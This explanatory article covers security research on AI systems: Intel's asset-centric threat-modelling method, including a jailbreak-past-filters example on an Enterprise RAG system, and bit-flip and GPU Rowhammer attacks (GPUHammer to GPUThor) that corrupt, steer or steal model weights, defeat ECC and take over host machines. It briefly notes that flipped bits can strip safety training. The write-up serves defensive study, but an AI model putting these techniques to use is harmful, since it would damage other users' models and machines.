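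Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG, a system that lets a company's staff ask a language model questions about internal documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. A second model turns the text of the company's documents, emails, chats and technical databases into lists of numbers, which the system stores in a searchable database. Filters screen the text before the system assembles the prompt and after the model replies.

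The analysis lists seven assets, including both models, the database and the staff's questions. For the database, it distinguishes an attacker who can read entries, one who can rewrite them, and one who can only add new ones. It also lists three potential vulnerabilities: an attacker might bypass the login system to manipulate requests, slip malicious instructions past the filters, or defeat the database's access controls to extract data.

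The next example is a jailbreak, an attempt to make the language model break its safety rules. The attacker must be able to craft questions, get past the filters, and see the unfiltered reply. Intel concludes that the database and the company's documents are well protected but that a skilled attacker might get past the filters, and it recommends concentrating on that weakness.

This is sensible advice, though an experienced security engineer might have given it without the method. The paper reports no attempt to carry out the jailbreak and no comparison with another method's findings. The case study also barely addresses changes to weights. Its summary mentions reading a model to steal it, but not memory faults. Instead of the graded capabilities, it mostly uses the familiar read, write and execute, keeping mainly "contribute". Readers have to rely on the fault-injection example to see how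 the method handles hardware attacks.

### How much depends on judgement

The comparison step is mechanical, but people have to fill in both lists, and the paper's own lists are not always consistent. In a second example, an AI coding assistant downloads an attacker's software package because it has the same name as one of the company's own. The text lists four requirements for this attack, including influence over the code the assistant generates, but the summary table omits that one. An attacker who lacks only that influence is therefore out of scope according to the text but in scope according to the table.

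Another problem is that "limited" can mean different things. In the backdoor example, changes to training data are limited because they must escape notice. A bit flip is limited because the attacker may not control which bit flips, but its effect on the model could be dramatic. Two careful analysts could therefore grade the same memory fault differently.

Nobody seems to have measured how often analysts disagree about these capabilities, but there is evidence from a similar task. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard, people grade a software flaw on eight metrics, and a formula turns the grades into a severity score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who graded common types of flaw inconsistently. The metrics with inconsistent grades included Attack Vector,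 which records whether the attacker can work over a network or needs local or physical access. Nine months later, 59 of the participants graded the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

Better training for analysts may not solve this. Wunder and colleagues found that correct grading had more to do with how clear the metrics were than with the graders' experience. In a preliminary survey of experienced users, they also found that grades for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability depended heavily on context, such as what data a system holds. Analysts using the Intel method have to give much the same kind of grade.

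Analysts sometimes disagree because a single flaw can be exploited in more than one way. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed both a difficult attack that depended on precise timing and an easier one that affected only availability. The organisation that scored it used the scenario with the greatest impact, while others might blend the two. Analysts using the Intel method could record each attack separately if they notice both. Finer categories may also help, though each one adds a boundary that people can disagree about. The latest version of CVSS splits one ambiguous metric, Attack Complexity, into two, and the Intel method splits "write" into several capabilities.

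### Testing a threat model

Worked examples serve as evidence in the Intel paper, as is common in this field. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, concludes with moderate confidence that threat modelling is useful for structuring risk, but notes that little of it has been validated against real incidents. It also warns against models in which the same experts supply the inputs and judge the results.

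An earlier asset-centric method for AI did go through a small test with users. As von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) report in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, four experts first produced a threat model of a clinical data platform, listing 44 threats. Seven other people then analysed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI, a tool that extracts the assets from a diagram and looks up the threats to each. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. According to the experts, four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, found all the relevant threats.

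That is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. The tool already contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had identified, so participants had to select threats rather than think of them. Von der Assen and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove the experts' list was complete. Given their work and the earlier asset-based method of Mauri and Damiani, the Intel paper's claim to be the "first bottom-up approach" to AI threat modelling is hard to accept without qualification. The graded capabilities and the way analysts match them to attacks seem more likely to be new.

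Another option is to test a method on a system with known flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with two deliberately insecure applications and two threat-modelling tools. The known flaws provide an answer key that does not depend on one expert's report, although someone still has to decide whether a threat the tool describes matches a given flaw. A tool can also score well by listing every threat, relevant or not. A comparable test of the Intel method might use a server with memory known to be vulnerable to Rowhammer and a training set with known poisoned examples. Several teams could analyse this system separately, which would also measure how much they disagree.

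### Starting from assets or from attacks

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast their bottom-up approach with top-down frameworks such as MITRE's ATLAS. A top-down analyst takes an attack from a catalogue and traces each of its steps through the product. A bottom-up analyst starts from the product's own vulnerabilities, works out what each would let an attacker do to an asset, then looks for attacks this would make possible.

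They object to working attack by attack mainly because of the labour involved. If a product has 50 known vulnerabilities and the catalogue contains 200 attacks, checking every pair by hand would take 10,000 judgements. Describing each vulnerability and each attack once, in the same vocabulary, takes 250 descriptions, which a program could then compare. This approach also saves labour each time the catalogue grows, and the catalogue is growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now publishes updates every month. For the same product, 45 new attacks would require 2,250 more checks by hand, or 45 new descriptions.

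They also object that a top-down analyst needs to see inside every system an attack passes through, including those of suppliers who will not allow it. And a hardware team that finds a new fault cannot quickly tell from a catalogue organised by attack which AI attacks the fault could support.

When the paper came out, the comparison program did not yet exist and the knowledge base was still under construction. In practice, the attacks in the knowledge base have to come from top-down catalogues and the research behind them. An attack that nobody has described cannot match anything in the footprint, however carefully the defenders have recorded their vulnerabilities. The footprint can still help in that case, because an entry such as "outsiders can write to the weights" is alarming even if no known attack uses it.

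Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept that the two approaches complement each other. They suggest that catalogues like ATLAS could list the capabilities each attack requires, so that defenders could use the same entries with either approach.

A more basic objection is to starting from assets at all. Adam Shostack, who wrote a book on threat modelling, argues that there is "no direct line from assets to threats". Gunnar Peterson, reviewing the book, preferred to start from assets at companies such as banks, because assets are easier to discuss with the rest of the company and to connect to business losses. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, responds with the example of a retail bank, where the obvious asset is money and the obvious place to start is the central ledger. Almost every system in the bank can reach the ledger, so anyone who lists them all ends up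 with a model of the bank's software, after more work than if they had started with the software. Shostack agrees with Peterson about the link to business losses, but thinks people who know the software should start with it.

The Intel method partly answers this objection, because its knowledge base supplies the missing link from assets to threats and it draws on existing analysis of the software. Deployed weights are also a more manageable asset than a bank's money, since relatively few programs need to handle them and none needs to change them once they are loaded. Training looks more like Shostack's bank, because everyone who supplies data, writes training code or sets a hyperparameter can affect the weights.

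## What a few flipped bits do to a model

An analyst using Intel's method would record any bit flip in the weights as a transient write, but some flips barely affect a model and others ruin it. Researchers have measured the difference by flipping bits in image classifiers and language models. Most did this in software, on their own copy of a model, which shows how sensitive the model is to flips but not whether an attacker could produce the same flips in somebody else's memory.

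### Why some bits matter more than others

Many models store each weight in 16-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. In the FP16 format, one bit gives the sign s, five bits give an exponent e and ten give a fraction f. Together they represent the number

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The spam filter's w₁ of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 (01110 in binary) and f = 0. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, and flipping the sign bit changes 0.5 to −0.5.

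Exponent bits matter most because they control how many times the value is doubled or halved. Trained weights are usually smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them enormous. The effect is even larger in BF16, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The same flip in BF16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. By contrast, *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on correcting memory errors, points out that flipping every fraction bit at once would change a weight by less than its own size.

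Experiments with random faults show the same pattern. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number silently corrupted the output of the language model Llama 3.2 in 24.2% of cases, almost 96 times the rate for low-order bits. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes 2,400 trials, each flipping one bit of a BF16 number in a model's saved intermediate results. On average, the text stayed close to the original in meaning unless the flip hit the top exponent bit. Both experiments put faults in values the model computes, not in its weights, but the number formats work the same way in both.

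To save memory, operators often convert weights to 8-bit integers, which is called quantisation. In the usual signed form, the top bit, or sign bit, counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the sign bit of 5 (00000101) gives −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. The model multiplies each integer by a scale to get the actual weight. In a common scheme, the scale is the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 127, so a single flip cannot change a weight by much more than that largest value. Under this scheme, an 8-bit weight cannot change from 0.5 to 32,768 unless the layer already has weights of about that size.

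### Thirteen flips in an image classifier

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) chose to attack 8-bit models in *Bit-Flip Attack* because of this limit. They found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight could wreck the image classifier ResNet-18. The 8-bit version lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after 100 random flips.

Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Rakin and colleagues simulated the flips. To choose them, they needed all the weights and some sample images, but not the correct labels, because they used the undamaged model's answers for comparison. The number of flips needed varied with the sample, from 8 to 31 over five trials on ResNet-32, a smaller 8-bit network.

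Researchers find sensitive weights with gradients, the same quantities that training uses to adjust them. A gradient measures how fast the output, or the model's error, changes as one weight changes. For a small change,

change in output ≈ gradient × change in weight

The spam message with three links comes from someone the recipient has written to twice. The filter gives it a score of 0.6 and blocks it. The gradient of the score is 3 for w₁, because the filter multiplies w₁ by the number of links. It is 2 for w₂ and 1 for b.

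| Parameter | Gradient | Effect of flipping the sign bit | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 3 | 0.5 becomes −0.5 | −2.4 |
| w₂ | 2 | −0.25 becomes 0.25 | 1.6 |
| b | 1 | −0.4 becomes 0.4 | 1.4 |

Only the flip in w₁ lets the message through, because it combines the largest gradient with the largest change in value. A weight with a large gradient would be less useful to an attacker if flipping its bits could only change it slightly. The formula is exact for this filter. In a network with many layers, the gradient is reliable only for small changes, so researchers have to run the model to see the effect of a large one.

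### One flip in a language model

A single flip might matter less in a language model, which has far more weights than ResNet-18. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They looked for flips that had a large estimated effect but kept the weight within the normal range for its layer, because extreme values can cause numerical errors that stop the program, which would reveal the attack.

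With BF16 weights, one bit flip was enough to reduce every model's score to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models had scored between 53% and 77% before the flip. Guessing would score about 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving recognisable answers. The scores come from 100 questions and the most damaging of three runs, so they are better evidence of the possible damage than of the typical damage.

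Which bits were flipped mattered far more than how many. In an earlier attack that Guo and colleagues cite, flipping 500 sign bits still left Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy at judging whether a review was positive. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the search found 40 bits that could each push the MMLU score below chance, compared with 15 in the 4-billion-parameter version. The search tested only 100 candidates at a time, so the true counts may be higher.

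The 8-bit models were somewhat more resistant when the attack could change only their 8-bit weights. It took five flips to reduce Gemma 3 12B's MMLU score to 4%. But quantised models usually keep a few parameters in floating point, and when the attack could change those too, one flip again reduced Gemma's score to zero.

### Fluent mistakes and chosen answers

A model that produces gibberish is likely to attract attention, so in *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to make models give answers that were wrong but still readable. They looked for bit flips that made the key words of a correct answer less likely without making the text as a whole too improbable. They tested five models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, flipping 50 bits in the 8-bit versions and 100 in the 4-bit versions.

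After the bit flips, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its score for natural-sounding language, as rated by GPT-4o, fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii.

That kind of answer could pass for an ordinary mistake, but the naturalness scores make the attack look stealthier than it was. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore correctness and coherence when scoring, and to give even meaningless text 60 to 80 if it contained recognisable words or phrases. Asked for the boiling point of water, the same damaged model replied that it was hoping for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". On the maths problems, the naturalness score of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 91.2 to 60.8, a drop in quality that its users would probably notice.

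The SBFA team next tried to choose the wrong answers a model would give. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) targeted two questions in three language models, who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest. The team needed between 3 and 14 bit flips to get the answers they wanted. For example, they made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador. Plausible mistakes were easier to produce than absurd ones. In one test, this pair of answers took four flips, while "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32.

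After the *TFL* attack, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B could still do maths, scoring 81% on GSM8K. The side effects on general knowledge are harder to judge, because the main results for *TFL* do not include scores from before the attack. The 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, after the attack, while Xu and colleagues had measured 74.8% for the undamaged model. The test settings may have differed, but the large gap suggests that the flips changed many more answers than the two targets.

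*PrisonBreak* (2024) reports that flipping a few bits can also weaken the safety training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. Its tests included real GPU memory.

### Answers that do not end

Many recent language models contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that some experts are unusually active when the model is about to end its answer. Flipping three bits in the router for each of these experts makes the router select them less often. The model then keeps writing, and customers who pay by the token are charged for the extra text.

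The paper calls the output "infinite" when it reaches a set limit, normally 1,024 tokens. The results varied widely between models. When the language model Mixtral sorted news articles by topic, six flips made its answers about three times as long on average, and 111 flips made them about 26 times as long. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 80% after the 111 flips. Phi-3.5's output grew by only 21% on a review-classification task after 48 flips. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's output grew far more on the same task, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 2% or less, so that attack would be easy to notice.

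These multiples are so large partly because a classification answer normally takes only a few words. The average increase of 5,912% in the abstract comes from a different experiment, in which Lin and colleagues switched the experts off by hand without flipping any bits.

### From a sensitive model to a feasible attack

All these attacks on language models require the attacker to know the weights, which is realistic for models that anyone can download but less so for private ones.

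| Study | How the researchers made the flips | What the attacker had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | Simulated | All the weights and some sample images |
| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* | Simulated | All the weights and some sample questions |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated | All the weights and two simple questions |
| Guo and colleagues, *TFL* | Simulated search, then a described Rowhammer set-up with no separate results | All the weights, the target questions and some unrelated ones |
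| Lin and colleagues | Simulated | All the weights and some sample texts |

*TFL* describes flipping bits with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, but does not say which of its results, if any, came from that experiment. In 16-bit form, each of the three models takes up about 16 GB or more, so the computer could not have held any of them whole in memory.

In a simulation, a researcher changes a bit with an ordinary program and then tests the model. An attacker has to get the bit to flip first:

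chance of success = chance that the chosen bits flip × chance that those flips do the damage

A simulation measures only the damage that bit flips do to the model. It assumes the attacker can make those flips, though in real memory the chance of that could be close to zero. Rowhammer works only on weak memory cells, whose positions vary from chip to chip. Each cell also tends to flip in one direction, so a cell that can turn a 1 into a 0 is no use if the attacker needs to turn a 0 into a 1.

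Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, estimated how much this matters. Suppose one bit in 100 million is weak, and the attacker has tested one gigabyte of memory. That gigabyte contains 262,144 blocks, called pages, and the attacker needs one with a weak cell in exactly the right position. The chance is about

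262,144 × 0.00000001 ≈ 0.0026

or roughly 1 in 380. For an attack that needs 28 exact bits, the chance is about 2 × 10^−113. But memory varies enormously. The server that Abumandour and colleagues used had about 37 weak bits per million, and at that rate a gigabyte would contain around ten suitable pages for any one bit. The single flip in *SBFA* could therefore be nearly impossible on one machine and quite practical on another.

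In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) used Rowhammer to attack 8-bit image and speech classifiers in a desktop computer's memory, also with full knowledge of the weights. They needed 24 flips for ResNet-18, compared with 13 in the 2019 simulation, because they could choose only bits that their memory was able to flip. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, 20 flips were enough in theory, but the attack failed when they kept only one in a thousand of the flippable cells to represent memory less prone to flips. Flips beyond the chosen ones reduced the damage, so precision also mattered.

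Real attacks are not always harder than simulated ones, however. Abumandour and colleagues dropped the requirement for exact bits and targeted the small share of parameters that quantised models keep in a wider number format. A random flip there tends to do much more damage than one among the 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, one random flip among these parameters typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

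They then produced the flips physically, on a server whose memory had a standard built-in protection against Rowhammer. The accuracy of all ten models they attacked, including four language models, fell to within about two percentage points of guessing. The attacker needed to know the model's design and run code on the same machine, but did not need the weights. Retraining a model on new data can make a list of exact target bits out of date, but it would not have changed this attack's targets. The attack was much cruder than *TFL*. It caused an average of about 130 flips in the targeted parameters of Llama 3.2 3B, and it could wreck the model but not choose its answers.

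Both *DeepHammer* and this attack targeted a computer's main memory, but large language models usually run from GPU memory. According to *GPUThor* (2026), earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs produced tens of flips per memory bank, far fewer than attacks on main memory.

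## Flipping bits in GPU memory, from GPUHammer to GPUThor

GPUHammer, the first published attack on the memory of a standalone graphics card, produced eight bit flips, and a single flip could make an image classifier no better than guessing. Later attacks on the same model of card corrupted the tables that control which program can use which part of memory, which gave the attacker access to everything on the card, including the weights.

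### Why reading memory can change it

Main memory and GPU memory are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell's capacitor. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read any data in a row, the chip has to open the whole row and copy it into a buffer.

Capacitors leak charge, so the memory regularly refreshes every row by reading it and restoring the charge. Opening a row makes cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. This is normally harmless because the next refresh restores their charge. But if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its value changes. The next refresh then preserves the error, because it restores whatever value the chip now reads.

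Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured how much room this leaves an attacker on the Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with a common type of graphics memory called GDDR6. The card refreshed each row about every 22 milliseconds, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row. A bank needs roughly 45 nanoseconds between openings, so the number that fits between two refreshes is

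22 ms / 45 ns ≈ 490,000

or about 40 times what the attacker needs. Refreshing 40 times as often would close the gap, but a bank can't serve programs while it is refreshing, so the card would lose much of its speed.

Rowhammer has also become easier as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites thresholds of about 139,000 row openings for DDR3 (an older type of main memory), 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and as few as 4,800 for a low-power version of DDR4.

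Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a defence inside the memory chip. The chip looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to keep the dangerous row from being detected. Newer memory standards include stronger measures. One gives a busy bank extra time for refreshes, and another counts how often each row is opened, which removes the limit on how many rows can be tracked.

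### Eight flips on a workstation card

The A6000 has 48 GB of memory, and cloud companies rent it out. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar searched four of its banks, about half a gigabyte, and found eight bits they could flip. Hu and colleagues say the search took roughly 30 hours.

The team then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, using four of the eight flips. Two of the four fell on the top exponent bit of a weight, where a flip makes the number enormous. This is what one of those two did to each model:

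| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

The models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The other two flips hit fraction bits and lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

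The table gives each model's lowest accuracy over 50 attempts. The weak cell can't be moved, so on each attempt the researchers shifted the model in memory to put a different weight on it. With the more damaging flips, the most successful of the first eight attempts already removed over 99% of the accuracy, averaged across the models. Most of the simulated attacks on language models depended on knowing every weight, whereas this one needed only luck and a few attempts. However, the attacker can't control what the model gets wrong, and would need a way to tell which attempt had worked, such as sending the model test images.

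The same attack did little to models stored with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips fell on a weight's top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find a flip in that position.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. This is possible when a cloud service lets customers take turns on one GPU, because one customer's data can stay in memory during another's turn. Both customers' data also have to be in the same memory bank. The attack relied on a popular memory manager that reuses freed memory in a predictable way. Error-correcting code (ECC), which can repair a single flipped bit, had to be off.

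An operator can remove some of these conditions without replacing the hardware. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card so that different customers' data never share a memory bank, and its confidential mode assigns each card to a single customer. According to Lin and colleagues, either feature would prevent one customer from tampering with another's model in this way.

### From weights to page tables

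Three attacks published in 2026 used the same kind of fault on a more valuable target, the page table. The system keeps a page table for each program, which lists the physical block, or frame, that holds each page of the program's memory. The hardware uses this table to find the right frame whenever the program reads or writes memory, so the program cannot reach a frame that its table doesn't list.

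Suppose an attacker's page is in frame 5 (0101 in binary) and the spam filter's weights are in frame 13 (1101). If the first bit of the frame number in the attacker's page table entry flips, the 5 becomes 13, and the attacker's program can read and edit the filter's weights. Nothing blocks this, because the corrupted page table is what normally keeps programs out of each other's memory. Nvidia GPUs keep their page tables in the GPU's own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits.

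The published attacks target an entry that points to a page table rather than to data. After a successful flip, the attacker can write new entries at will and reach all the memory on the card. In the terms of Intel's asset-centric method, one flip takes the attacker from a limited, transient write to reading every weight and making arbitrary changes. The models' sensitivity to particular bits no longer matters, because the attacker can use ordinary instructions to write any value to any weight.

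Hu and colleagues gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory and all of the main memory of its host computer. They tested 25 cards and found nearly all the A6000s among them vulnerable, whereas the GPUHammer team had found flips on only one card. Their attack averaged 129 flips per bank, 64 times as many as GPUHammer.

GeForge, the second of the three, achieved similar access. In the *GeForge* slides, Wan reports that a single bit flip was enough for arbitrary reading and writing, and adds the RTX 3060, a consumer card, to the list of vulnerable GPUs.

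The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), came from the same University of Toronto group as GPUHammer. After taking control of an A6000's page tables, the researchers copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory and stole secret keys from an encryption library while it was using the card. Memory faults can therefore expose a model's weights as well as corrupt them.

They also found a way to ruin a model that is harder to detect. Most AI software on Nvidia cards uses a shared library called cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, and the library's code sits in GPU memory while it runs. Changing one instruction in that code cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. This wasn't an attack on the parameters in the narrow sense, because the weights were still correct. A defender who compared them with the original file, even in memory, would have found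 nothing wrong.

### What an IOMMU stops

A GPU can read and write its host's main memory directly, without involving the CPU in each transfer. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits each device to the parts of main memory that the operating system has opened to it, much as a page table limits a program.

Turning on the IOMMU stops the host takeovers in GDDRHammer and GeForge, because an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables still can't use them to access arbitrary host memory. But many machines run without it. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a report that these attacks need the IOMMU to be disabled, "as is the default in BIOS settings" (the settings a computer starts up with).

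GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on because the GPU wrote only to memory it was allowed to write to. A GPU needs write access to some of the main memory its driver uses, and the driver relies on the data there being valid. Lin and colleagues corrupted that data, which made the driver write where it should not. Because the driver runs with the full privileges of the operating system, this gave them a root shell, a command line with complete control of the machine.

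| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | Widest access shown | Effect of the IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaging another user's model | None |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | All GPU memory and all host memory | Protects the host |
| GeForge | 18 | All GPU memory and all host memory | Protects the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | All GPU memory and root on the host | Does not stop the takeover |

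The flip counts come from a comparison in *GPUThor*, the Toronto group's next paper. Its figure for GDDRHammer corresponds to about 95 flips per bank, while Hu and colleagues give an average of 129 and mention around 2,000 flips per gigabyte in one configuration. The order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact count, which depends on the card and on how the researchers ran the search.

GeForge achieved far more than GPUHammer with hardly more flips, so the flip rate alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. The table also shows that an IOMMU can't fully protect a model. In all four attacks, the weights were at risk in the GPU's own memory, and traffic between a GPU and that memory doesn't pass through the IOMMU. Turning on the IOMMU protects the server, which matters because an intruder with root access can also change weights from there, but it doesn't protect the copy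 of the model on the card.

ECC would have stopped all four. At these flip rates, two flips almost never land close enough together to defeat it.

### Hundreds of thousands of flips

*GPUThor*, published in August 2026, removed that protection by producing far more flips. The researchers worked out when the memory's built-in defence takes effect, and managed to disturb the vulnerable rows much more intensely between refreshes. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards of the same generation, with ECC off:

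| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Pairs of flips in the same 16 bytes | Triples in the same 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The pairs and triples are totals for the four banks searched on each card, while the flips per gigabyte are scaled up from those banks. The A6000's rate is over 7,000 times GPUHammer's. The A5000's is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that researchers have reached in ordinary DDR4 main memory. There was only one card of each model, so the A5000's high rate may be specific to that card.

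More flips make it easier to hit one chosen bit of one chosen weight. A 4-kilobyte page contains 32,768 bits, so if a gigabyte has F flips spread evenly, the expected number of pages with a flip in the right position is

F / 32,768

For GPUHammer's 16 flips, the expected number is about 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000. For the A5000, it is about 11.5. That would make the most precise simulated attacks, in which a single chosen flip wrecks a language model, feasible on this card. The estimate assumes that the attacker can move the model in 4-kilobyte steps. Nvidia's driver mostly allocates memory in 2-megabyte blocks, which lowers the A5000's expected number to about 0.02. The estimate also ignores the direction of each flip and applies only with ECC off.

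The higher rate also saves the attacker time. An attacker using GPUHammer's technique needed almost 22 hours to take over the page tables of an A6000, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable flip. *GPUThor*'s technique cut that to about a minute, and the attack didn't take much longer on any of the four cards.

### Why three errors can pass for one

The ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. The simplest code with this property stores every bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. No other four-bit pattern is valid.

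| Flips | 0000 becomes, for example | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, the only valid word one flip away |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| 3 | 0111 | "Restores" 1111, which is wrong |

The decoder works only from the stored bits, on the assumption that a few flips are more likely than many, which is reasonable for the stray faults ECC was designed for. With three flips, the data is one bit away from a valid word that was never stored, so the decoder flips a fourth bit, produces that wrong word, and records a successful repair.

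Storing everything four times would waste memory, so practical codes add a few check bits to a larger block. Nvidia doesn't publish the details of its code, but the Toronto researchers infer from the errors they observed that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. The table therefore counts pairs and triples in blocks of that size. In a code like this, some triples, but not all, lead to a false repair. The researchers observed one false repair on the A6000, which reported a corrected error when it had actually flipped a fourth bit.

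### Crashes, silent corruption and takeover

*GPUThor* could test ECC on only one of its four cards, an A6000 in the researchers' own laboratory. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers turn ECC on. With ECC on, they produced 94 double errors and one silent corruption in four banks of the A6000. Four banks of the same card had yielded about 57,000 flips with ECC off, so ECC was still correcting or detecting almost all errors.

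A crash is by far the most common outcome. When one of these cards detects an error that it can't correct, it stops every program and needs a reset. The researchers caused this about once an hour on the A6000. An earlier study they cite found that cloud providers typically take about 20 minutes to restore a machine, which would add up to about five and a half hours of lost service a day. The weights can be reloaded from disk, but the model is unavailable in the meantime. Nvidia's data-centre cards from the A100 onwards can confine such an error to the program it affects.

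Silent corruption is rare but worse for integrity, because the model keeps running on false data. To attack the weights directly and keep the model running with ECC on, an attacker needs at least three flips in the same 16 bytes, which hold only eight 16-bit weights. The false repair then adds a fourth flip in a fixed place. One of the four might hit a top exponent bit, but the attacker has very few such bits to choose from. So on this card, ECC still seems to be a strong defence against direct attacks on weights, although a single event is not enough to estimate a rate.

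The most serious outcome is takeover of the host, which an attacker can also achieve with double errors. After a card detects an uncorrectable error, its programs can keep using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before the driver stops them. That is long enough to take over the host if the data is part of a page table. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in locations where they could be used for this, as was the silent corruption.

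| | Double error | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Usable cases found on the A6000 | 26 | 1 |
| What happens to the GPU | It crashes within about 10 ms | It keeps running |
| Root on the host with the IOMMU off | Yes | Yes |
| Root on the host with the IOMMU on | Not shown | Yes |

In these tests the attacker had an ordinary account on a machine whose GPU nobody else was using. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper shows this only for the A6000, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) correctly states. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, given its flip rate and its two triples.

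Even where ECC failed to stop the attack, it made it much slower. Finding usable errors on the A6000 without causing a crash took about four days, compared with under a minute to find a usable flip when ECC was off. Weak cells differ from chip to chip, so the attacker would have to do this search on the card they meant to attack. That would take days of access to the same machine, which an employee with a workstation could have but a customer who rents a different machine each day would not.

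### Nvidia's advice

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on system-level ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. This was reasonable at the time because all eight known flips were in different rows, so ECC would have corrected them. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3% to 10%, according to GPUHammer's measurements.

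ECC is off by default on cards with GDDR6 memory, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it still off, despite the advice. The researchers told Nvidia about their attack in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its notice.

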